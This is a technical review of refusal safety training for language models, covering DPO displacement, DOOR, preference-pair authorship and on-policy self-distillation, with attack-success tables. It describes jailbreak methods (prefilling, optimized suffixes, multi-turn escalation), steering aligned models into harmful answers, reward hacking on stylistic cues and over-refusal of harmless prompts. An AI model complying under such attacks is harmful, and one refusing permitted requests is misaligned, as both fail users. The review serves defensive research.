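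The simple softmax example can't produce this result, because raising one option's logit and lowering another's always increases the first option's probability. Shared weights make the result possible. A model summarizes the text so far in a vector, its hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit by taking the dot product of this vector and a vector for that token. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

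Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (0.2, −1). A step in that direction changes the logits by −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". This makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels the agreement coordinate.

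Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They took two instruction-tuned models, sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had a judge label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals over other responses and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. The models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on new prompts were similar. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers, also lowered the refusal rate.

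To predict which pairs cause displacement, they derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y^+,y^-)=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

Here $H^+$ is the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over the preferred response $y^+$, and $H^-$ is the same sum over the rejected response $y^-$. The angle brackets are the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A higher score means the two responses put the model in more similar internal states. Because long rejected responses tend to get high scores, Razin and colleagues used averages instead of sums when filtering safety data. With averages, two responses with identical embeddings score 0, and two with embeddings at right angles score $-\|H^+\|^2$.

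They tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, training on groups with higher scores always reduced the probability of the preferred responses more. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the size of this drop.

The filter keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which pair a refusal with a compliant answer. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

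The result seems to conflict with the squeezing account, because the damaging pairs came from the model itself, while DPO on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a range of other models, caused no displacement. But the two accounts describe different ways for a negative to fail. It can be so unlikely that pushing it down mostly makes other responses more likely, or so similar to the preferred response that both become less likely. An answer that the model would plausibly write and that clearly differs from a refusal avoids both problems, but a well-aligned model seldom produces one.

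Preferred responses still lose probability in more recent safety training. *Suan* (2026) reports a pronounced drop on Gemma-2 with both DPO and SafeDPO, a DPO variant designed for safety. The paper's method prevented the drop by adding a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, and it came close to DPO's harmlessness scores without the same increase in over-refusal.

### Limiting the push

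To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland make the rejected responses more likely before DPO pushes them down. They first trained a Qwen1.5 model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ran DPO. Before DPO, judges preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, the figure was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Squeezing was also weaker. With violation data, though, this method would mean teaching the model to write harmful answers and then relying on DPO to undo that training.

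Other methods change the optimization. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that rejected responses do harm mainly once their probability is extremely low, and weakens their gradient only in that case. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to updates along directions where the loss has high curvature, and uses an optimizer that favors flatter regions.

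Zhao and colleagues designed their method specifically for refusals. They start from the weight that DPO gives to each pair:

$$w=\frac{\rho_h^{\beta}}{\rho_r^{\beta}+\rho_h^{\beta}},\qquad \rho_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the refusal $r$ becomes more likely relative to the harmful response $h$, whether because $r$ became more likely or because $h$ became less likely. If each token of a 100-token harmful response becomes 10% less likely and the refusal stays the same, then with $\beta=0.5$ the weight falls to about 0.005. DPO has then nearly stopped training on the pair, although the refusal is no more likely than before.

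Dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR) separates the two goals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is recovery training, which continues at full strength however unlikely the harmful response becomes. The second is negative preference optimization (NPO), a method for making a model unlearn specific text. Simply minimizing $\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)$ would never end, because a log probability has no minimum. NPO's loss can't go below zero, and its gradient with respect to $\log\pi_\theta(h\mid x)$ is $2\rho_h^\beta/(1+\rho_h^\beta)$. With $\beta=0.5$, this gradient starts at 1, then falls to 0.18 when the response is 100 times less likely than it was initially, and to 0.02 when it is 10,000 times less likely.

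NPO's limit is relative to the reference model, so at first it pushes down a nearly impossible response as strongly as a likely one. DOOR may avoid some of the resulting squeeze because its harmful responses come from a copy of the model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to comply. These should be closer to what the original model would write than responses written by a person or an unrelated model.

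W-DOOR, the weighted version, also gives each refusal token its own weight:

$$w_t=\left(\frac{\pi^*(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is a model already safety-trained with DPO, and $\tau$ was 5. If $\pi^*$ makes a token 32 times more likely than the reference does, the token counts double. The weighting is meant to concentrate training on words such as "cannot" that turn a reply towards refusal.

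Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, adding ordinary Alpaca instructions to preserve general ability. The table gives Llama's results in percent. The first three columns are attack success rates, and "multi-turn" means an attack that escalates over a conversation.

| Training | Prefilling | Optimized suffix | Multi-turn | Refusals on XSTest |
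|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| Recovery examples only | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

Training on recovery examples alone provided nearly all of DOOR's protection against prefilling. Pushing down harmful responses as well, as DOOR does, made a larger difference against optimized suffixes, where it cut the attack success rate by about a third on both models. Against multi-turn attacks it helped slightly on Llama, but on Gemma the success rate rose from 50.5% to 52.5%. W-DOOR lowered the Gemma rate to 34.7%, so its token weights seem to matter more in that case.

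W-DOOR also refused somewhat more often on XSTest than DOOR. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the randomly cut openings end before anything harmful appears, which could teach the model to refuse after harmless words. The starting rate of 40.9% is far above the 7.6% that Yang and colleagues measured for the similar Llama-3.1-8B, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

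None of these methods was best against every attack. Representation rerouting, an earlier defense that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, limited the success rate on Llama to 21.3% for multi-turn attacks and 4.5% for suffix attacks, but prefilling attacks still succeeded 33.8% of the time.

Training against harmful responses seems less reliable without a refusal to train towards. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried NPO on harmful responses alone as a baseline, but dropped it because it didn't work well on the paper's benchmarks "after much tuning". This is only one failed attempt, and earlier work had reported strong results with NPO.

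### Negatives and unfamiliar prompts

The squeezing account describes the effect of a single update, but training consists of many updates, and their positive and negative parts interact. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (December 2025, revised 2026) that the effect of one step may not persist. They also found that negatives can help a model generalize.

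Their method works backwards from the end of training. They collect the final model's responses to a set of prompts and define a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ that is low when a model is likely to give those responses. At earlier checkpoints, they compare the gradient of this loss with the gradient of one part of the training loss:

$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

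A positive $\delta$ means this part of training moves the model towards its final behavior. Because gradients add up, Wang and colleagues could measure the effects of the preferred and rejected responses separately. They could not have done this by tracking probabilities alone.

The study trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO on UltraFeedback. On prompts like those in training, the preferred responses accounted for most of Pythia's movement towards its final behavior, and the rejected responses did not clearly push it in any direction. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which were not in the training data, the preferred responses initially moved both models towards their final behavior while the rejected responses moved them away from it. Later in training, these effects reversed.

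Wang and colleagues also removed each part during the phase when it was pulling the model away from its final behavior, because moving towards that behavior isn't necessarily an improvement. Both removals lowered the model's win rate, so the negatives were useful even early in training, apparently because they kept the model from following the preferred responses too closely. A version of DPO that gradually shifts all of the weight from the preferred responses to the negatives also beat standard DPO on both models and on Llama3-8B.

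This is good evidence against removing off-policy negatives, since the responses in UltraFeedback also came from other models. But the experiments tested helpfulness, where a rejected answer is often just a weaker answer and the most likely alternative may be good. After a harmful opening, the most likely alternative may be another harmful continuation. The closest test for refusals is probably DOOR's result on optimized suffixes, which used HarmBench requests from outside the training data. Adding the negative to recovery training lowered the attack success rate from 14.3% to 9.3% on Llama and from 15.6% to 10.6% on Gemma.

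## Preference pairs from the model itself and from other authors

DPO trains a model on the difference between a preferred and a rejected response to the same request, so it matters who wrote each one. If they have different authors, the model can lower its loss by moving towards the style of the preferred response's author and away from the other's, whether or not it learns to refuse.

### Seven ways to build the pairs

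In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues tested how much the authorship of preference pairs matters for safety. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. They then built seven sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and ran DPO on each set for three passes with $\beta=0.1$.

For one set, the model in training wrote several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Two other sets used the same selection method, one on responses from all six models and the other on a pool that also included GPT-4o and four larger open models. Three more sets had no selection step. In these, the model's own response was always the rejected one, and the preferred one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the dataset, where people had chosen it over another response. The last set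 kept the dataset's original human-labeled pairs.

The table gives attack success rates in percent on the first 100 AdvBench requests.

| Preferred and rejected responses | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the model's own | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |
| Human-labeled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Pool of 6 models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
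| Pool of 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Larger model's over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o's over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Human-chosen over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |

Pairs written entirely by the model itself gave the lowest rate on all six models. With only 100 requests, a rate of 16% has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points, so some of the smaller gaps could be luck. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, the gap between the model's own pairs and the human-labeled or pooled ones is only two or three replies. The bottom three rows exceed the top row by 29 to 59 points, which is unlikely to be luck. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, the model's own pairs again gave the safest models.

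The top ranking depends on how the replies are scored. Wang and colleagues use a GPT-4o judge, but they also report a cruder measure that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. On that measure, the pool of 11 models did as well as the model's own pairs on Llama-3.1-8B and better on the other five models. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with its own pairs. The judge is the better guide to harm, because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase. Part of the difference between the two sets seems to be in how the models word their refusals.

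The requests were also plain ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether own-model pairs help against prefilling or optimized suffixes.

### Learning who wrote the response

To find an explanation, Wang and colleagues compared the model's own pairs with pairs that combined a GPT-4o response with one of the model's. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps on the GPT-4o pairs, but declined slowly and stayed fairly high on the model's own pairs.

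A small change in style is enough to produce such a collapse. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on a pair reaches 0.01 when

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\approx 46$$

where $r$ is the preferred response and $h$ the rejected one. If both are 200 tokens long, the model gets there by making each token of $r$ about 12% more likely and each token of $h$ about 11% less likely. It could do that by favoring GPT-4o's vocabulary and layout throughout, without becoming much more likely to refuse. By then, DPO has practically stopped training on the pair.

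To check whether the two kinds of response were easy to tell apart, Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to output 1 for preferred responses and 0 for rejected ones. Its scores clustered at 1 and 0 with almost no overlap on the GPT-4o pairs, but overlapped much more on the model's own pairs. They conclude that the mixed pairs let the model exploit superficial cues, which they describe as reward hacking.

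Across models and datasets, attack success rates were lowest when the classifier could separate the paired responses moderately well. Safety was also worse when the responses were very hard to separate, possibly because they barely differed in safety or were labeled inconsistently.

Even a perfect set of refusals and harmful answers should be easy to separate, because refusals look different from compliance, so easy separation isn't a fault in itself. Razin and colleagues' filter, which kept the pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal state, raised refusal rates when both responses came from the same model. The problem is probably that something other than refusal makes the pairs separable, and a classifier's loss alone can't show what makes them separable.

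The team looked for the superficial cue by removing three candidates, one at a time, from the pairs in which the preferred response was human-chosen. The starting rate of 51% matches the result for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Matched average lengths | 49% |
| Removed stray markers, speaker labels and list symbols | 60% |
| Kept only pairs with equal relevance scores | 53% |

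The model's own responses had been much longer than the dataset's and differed in how closely they addressed the prompt, so all three cues were reasonable candidates. None of the changes clearly helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that more complex hidden features were responsible. They didn't remove all three cues at once, so a model could have switched from one to another. Nobody identified the feature that the model used, so the evidence that authorship was the shortcut is indirect.

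### Mismatched pairs and off-policy negatives

In the three worst sets, the model wrote the rejected responses and other authors wrote the preferred ones, so these results may not be evidence against using harmful responses written by others. The table groups the results by who wrote the responses and gives attack success rates averaged over the six models, excluding the mixed pools.

| | Model's own response rejected | Someone else's response rejected |
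|---|---|---|
| Model's own response preferred | 14% | not tested |
| Someone else's response preferred | 54% to 57% | 26% |

Both responses in the human-labeled pairs are off-policy, yet these pairs did far better than pairs with on-policy negatives and preferred responses from another source. The human-chosen set takes its preferred responses from the same source as the human-labeled pairs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the rejected responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the model's own raised the average rate from 26% to 57%, and the rate rose on every model. So on-policy negatives don't help if the preferred response comes from another source.

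*More is Less* doesn't test the pairing that matters most for off-policy violation data, the model's own refusal with a harmful answer by another author. A model trained on such pairs might learn only to keep its own style, which would lower the loss without making the model safer, but the paper can't confirm this.

The worst results may also have a simpler explanation. When Wang and colleagues always preferred the outside response, they did not check that it was safer. The models already had safety training, so some of their own responses must have been refusals. Rejecting those would teach a model to refuse less, especially if the human-chosen response was only the less harmful of two bad answers. Even when both responses were refusals, training could have lowered refusal rates through likelihood displacement. The paper describes versions in which a reward model chose between the model's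 own response and one from GPT-4o or a larger model, but the full table of safety results omits them.

Comparing only the sets that used a reward model gives a fairer estimate of the effect of authorship. The average rate was 14% for the model's own pairs, 22% for the pool of 11 models and 28% for the pool of six. Mixing authors still seems to raise the rate, but by much less than in the worst rows. The comparison is still imperfect because a larger pool also changes the quality of the best and worst responses.

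*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner comparison, from the training of a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at the video company Bilibili. For safety, the developers always used the model's own response as the rejected one and varied only the source of the refusal. People wrote the refusals in one version, and the model wrote them under a system prompt in the other. The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model. Training the model to prefer them made it refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. The model's own refusals had neither effect.

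This supports the view that an unfamiliar preferred response can do damage by itself. However, the report gives no figures for the comparison, and the damage was in the opposite direction, towards too much refusal. The data may explain the difference. If every outside response is a refusal, a model that learns to imitate the author will refuse more. The preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are more varied, so a model can imitate them without refusing.

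A more recent comparison, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found smaller gaps. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with either the dataset's own pairs or pairs chosen from 50 responses that each model wrote per prompt. In the model-written pairs, the preferred response was one that two scoring models rated as both safe and helpful, and the rejected response was the most harmful one. Alpaca's harmful rate on AdvBench was 58.1% with its own pairs and 66.3% with the dataset's. Vicuna's rates were 3.5% and 7.6%, and Mistral's was below 0.2% with either set.

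According to the paper, Alpaca-7B wrote the dataset's pairs, and the Alpaca model in training was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B. Both sets of pairs were therefore close to on-policy for this model, yet it showed the largest gap in percentage points. Most of that gap probably comes from better selection out of 50 candidates rather than a change of author.

Training on pairs that include the model's own harmful replies can also fail completely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes three rounds of DPO across two generations of the model. One round used pairs from a public dataset, one paired refusals with the model's own harmful replies, and one used about 28,400 pairs from third parties. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. The round that used the model's own replies had nearly perfect training metrics,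 but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests. This is a very small test, and the report attributes the failure to a small dataset and a strong initial tendency to comply. Still, a model can evidently fit its preference data without becoming safer, even when it wrote the harmful replies itself.

### Harmful responses from the aligned model itself

Preference pairs from the model itself need harmful responses in the model's own style. If the model nearly always refuses, the worst of several samples may just be a clumsier refusal, and DPO then trains the model to prefer one refusal over another.

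*From Threat to Tool* (2025) introduces Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection, a method for getting harmful responses from the aligned model itself. It looks for signs during generation that the model is about to refuse and steers it towards answering. The harmful answer becomes the rejected response and the model's own refusal the preferred one, so both come from the same model. The paper offers this as an alternative to human-labeled preference data, which is slow and costly to collect, and to other synthetic methods, which often need complex iterative prompting or additional models.

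Responses obtained by steering the model are on-policy only in a limited sense, because the model would rarely reach that point in a reply on its own. The steering might also leave traces in the text, and a model could learn to avoid those traces instead of the harm. Like any stored data, these pairs become outdated as the model changes during training, whereas on-policy distillation keeps sampling from the current model.

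### When other models' responses help more

The main evidence for off-policy pairs concerns general helpfulness. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models in two rounds of DPO. The pairs in each round came either from UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many different models, or from the current model. PairRM, a small preference model, picked the preferred response in both cases so that the labels would be comparable.

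The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 in percent, adjusted for length.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Other models, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
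| Own, then other models | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, always gained more from its own responses. Phi-2, the smallest and least trained model, did slightly better with other models' responses. Zephyr, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, did best when it trained on other models' responses first and then on its own.

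Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model rarely writes anything good enough to learn from, so it needs diverse examples of better and worse responses. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it can already write good responses and benefits most from high-quality pairs.

They tested this on Zephyr with off-policy pairs that Llama-3 wrote. Llama-3's responses were better than UltraFeedback's and less diverse, meaning that the log probabilities of the two responses in a pair differed less under the model. In the first round, Llama-3's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 5.6 for Zephyr's own pairs and 12.7 for UltraFeedback's. After a round on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's pairs added 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own and 3.0 for more UltraFeedback. Llama-3's pairs thus behaved much like Zephyr's own, which suggests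 that the contrast within a pair matters at least as much as whether the model in training wrote it.

To find out which stage a model is in, Sun and colleagues compare its responses with those in the off-policy dataset. For each of 2,000 prompts, they take two responses from the model, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and two from the dataset, $y'_1$ and $y'_2$. PairRM judges all four combinations, and the score is the share that the model's own responses win:

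$$B=\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_i \text{ preferred to } y'_j\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when PairRM prefers the model's response and 0 otherwise. A score below 0.5 means the model is in the injection stage, where off-policy pairs should help more. Above 0.5, the model's own pairs should help more. Llama-3 started at 0.62, Zephyr at 0.40 and Phi-2 at 0.23. One round of training on UltraFeedback raised Zephyr's score to 0.66, which is consistent with its later gain from training on its own responses. Measuring the score takes about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO training.

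The rule failed once among these three models. After a round of training on its own responses, Zephyr scored 0.58 but still gained more from UltraFeedback (8.5 points) than from its own responses (5.5 points). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's own pairs. The boundary between stages also depends on the judge and the dataset, so a model can be in one stage relative to a weak dataset and in the other relative to a strong one.

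The study used AlpacaEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and has no results for harmful requests or attacks. The two-stage account may be compatible with *More is Less*, where every model had already trained on 50,000 safety examples before DPO. If that training put the models in the later stage, both studies would predict an advantage for the model's own pairs.

The studies disagree about whether the source of the pairs matters for general ability. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that each model's average score on five general benchmarks varied by at most 2 percentage points across data sources. They conclude that the problem with mixed authors is specific to safety. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and commonsense reasoning, which DPO on chat responses would hardly change, whereas AlpacaEval scores differ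 widely between sources. Scores on individual benchmarks also varied more than the averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 37% on the knowledge test MMLU when trained to prefer GPT-4o's responses over its own, and 47% when trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it scored 50% and 39% respectively.

For refusals, the two-stage account suggests starting with other authors' pairs if the model still complies with most harmful requests, then switching to the model's own pairs once it can refuse well. A safety judge could replace PairRM in the boundary score. Neither study tested this order on harmful requests. The score would also miss one problem that *More is Less* raises, because it compares the quality of responses from the two sources but doesn't check whether the same author wrote both responses in a pair.

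## Correcting the model on responses it samples itself

In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes a new reply at every training step, so the training data doesn't become outdated. A frozen copy of the same model, given extra guidance such as an instruction to refuse, corrects each reply token by token. Developers don't need to collect harmful responses, because a model that still complies with some harmful requests produces its own during training.

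### Scoring each token with a guided copy

Fu and colleagues adapted the method to refusals in May 2026. Earlier work had applied it to reasoning problems, with a verified solution as the guidance. Their version, OPSA, repeats three steps:

1. The student, which is the model in training, samples a reply to a prompt without any guidance.
2. The frozen copy reads the same prompt with an instruction in front of it. For a harmful prompt the instruction forbids any help, and for a harmless one it forbids refusing. The copy writes nothing, but at each position in the student's reply it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
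3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's at every position.

With $c$ for the guidance, $\pi_0$ for the frozen copy and $\pi_\theta$ for the student, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{live}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big]\right]$$

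The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and training changes the student only where they differ. Suppose the student, about to answer a harmful prompt, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.8, "I" 0.1 and all other tokens together 0.1. The guided copy, which is likely to write "I can't", gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. If the other tokens are treated as one option, the divergence is about 1.80, and "I" contributes the most to it.

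*ThinkSafe* has the guided copy write the replies instead, and the student imitates the ones that pass the safety filter through ordinary SFT. Leaving out the filter, the loss on harmful prompts is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frozen}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid c,x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $y$ comes from the guided copy, so the student is trained only to continue safe beginnings, not its own mistakes. The target at each position is also a single token instead of a full probability distribution. If the copy gave two equally good words similar probabilities, the stored reply contains only one of them, and SFT pushes that word's probability towards 1.

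Live sampling lets a model practice recovering from harmful openings it wrote itself, but only while it still writes such openings. Reinforcement learning has the same limit.

Researchers disagree about which direction of the KL divergence to use. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which gives the copy a written policy, puts the student's distribution first. It argues that safety training should stop the student from giving probability to responses that break the policy, and that the student needn't reproduce everything the copy might write. Fu and colleagues compared the options on Qwen3-0.6B. The direction in the formula above led to fewer harmful replies than the reverse (11.8% against 13.6%) but more refusals of harmless prompts (10.3% against 8.5%). For their main results they averaged the two directions, which led to the most harmful replies (15.4%) and the fewest refusals of harmless prompts (6.4%).

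### Three kinds of supervision on the same prompts

OPSA's main experiment is the cleanest available comparison between live and stored responses, because all the training prompts come from one dataset. Jiang, Xu and colleagues built that dataset in *SafeChain* (2025) by having a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 answer 50,000 harmful and harmless prompts five times each. They kept a prompt only if a classifier judged all five answers safe, then picked one answer at random. This left 40,000 prompts, each paired with a trace (the model's written reasoning and its answer).

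Fu and colleagues trained three versions of each of five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The first version imitated the SafeChain traces, the second imitated the model's own frozen traces, as in *ThinkSafe*, and the third trained on live replies with OPSA. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models. The composite score is 100 minus the average of five error rates, three for harmful replies and two for refusals of harmless prompts.

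| Supervision | Harmful replies | Refusals of harmless prompts | Composite safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| Another model's traces | 41.3 | 1.6 | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| The model's own frozen traces | 17.2 | 9.9 | 85.7 | 64.8 |
| Live replies | 12.5 | 7.0 | 89.7 | 67.9 |

Training on live replies yielded average scores 4.0 points higher on composite safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than training on frozen self-written traces. The safety gain ranged from 8.9 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model to 0.3 on Qwen3-8B, which had little room to improve. Qwen3-1.7B also became safer, but it refused 11.9% of harmless prompts after live training, compared with 4.6% after training on frozen traces. Much of the reasoning gain came from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without it, the average reasoning gain would be about 1.6 points.

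The largest safety gain in the table comes from replacing another model's traces with the model's own, but authorship may not be the main reason. The 70B model that wrote the SafeChain traces was not instructed to refuse, and Jiang and colleagues found that it answered only 55.3% of StrongREJECT requests safely. They also kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe, which favors easy prompts. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing, compared with 77% for one it answers safely 95% of the time.

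*ThinkSafe* applied the same filter to answers the model wrote without the refusal instruction. Training on these answers raised Qwen3-8B's error score, an average of three harmful-reply rates and one over-refusal rate, from 19.6% to 21.3%. Training on answers written with the instruction reduced it to 4.5%. Much of the benefit of self-written traces therefore depends on the instruction.

Which model wrote the traces seems to matter more for reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when *ThinkSafe* trained it on traces that a similarly sized R1 model had written under the refusal instruction, and by 0.5 points when *ThinkSafe* trained it on its own traces.

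The comparison between frozen and live replies isn't perfectly controlled either. On harmless prompts, OPSA's copy is instructed to be helpful, whereas the frozen replies come from the model without guidance. This difference could explain some of the drop in needless refusals. OPSA also compares full sets of probabilities, which a method with frozen replies could do too.

### Where live training helps against attacks

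Fu and colleagues then attacked the models using 159 HarmBench requests. Their prefilling test places a short sentence of agreement at the start of the model's reasoning. In the iterative search, another model rewrites the request over several rounds in response to the target's answers. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over attempts. This average can hide requests for which only a few attempts succeed.

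| Model | Prefilling, untrained | Prefilling, frozen traces | Prefilling, live replies | Search, untrained | Search, frozen traces | Search, live replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 49.5 | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 41.3 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.2 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 48.8 | 34.8 | 25.8 |
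| R1-Distill-8B | 26.6 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 20.5 |

Live training gave the lowest prefilling rate on every model. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the rate was 3.6% with live training and 14.3% with frozen traces. This form of prefilling is easy to resist, though, because the supplied sentence contains nothing harmful and the model can still reconsider before it answers. The test doesn't show whether live training helps a model recover after several sentences of harmful text, which is what recovery examples teach.

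Under iterative search, live training did worse than frozen traces on three of the five models, but the choice of method seems to make no overall difference, as the averages over all five are 22.0% and 21.8%. On jailbreak prompts written by people, live training helped on all three Qwen3 models, but the jailbreak success rate on R1-Distill-8B rose from 10.8% to 20.9%.

### Later comparisons

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) compared OPSA, *ThinkSafe* and GRPO on three models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues had not compared OPSA with reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO. The table gives the averages in percent.

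| Training | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 0.9 | 68.0 |
| *ThinkSafe* | 81.0 | 3.2 | 66.4 |
| OPSA | 92.9 | 9.9 | 66.4 |
| GRPO | 88.1 | 9.7 | 65.9 |

Training on live replies again made the models safer than training on frozen traces did. But OPSA's models now refused about three times as many harmless prompts as *ThinkSafe*'s, so some of the safety gain may come from refusing more often in general. Their advantage in reasoning also disappeared. OPSA made all three models safer than GRPO did, although the GRPO setup was modest, with four samples per prompt.

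Liu and colleagues found a more worrying weakness when they attacked Qwen3-4B on 100 AdvBench requests. The OPSA model did slightly better than the *ThinkSafe* model under two kinds of iterative search. But it defended only 63% of the time against suffixes optimized to make the model skip its reasoning and begin with a compliant answer, compared with 88% for the *ThinkSafe* model and 79% for the untrained one. The paper doesn't explain why OPSA made the model more vulnerable. The result comes from only one model, but it conflicts with the idea that live training generally protects the start of a reply.

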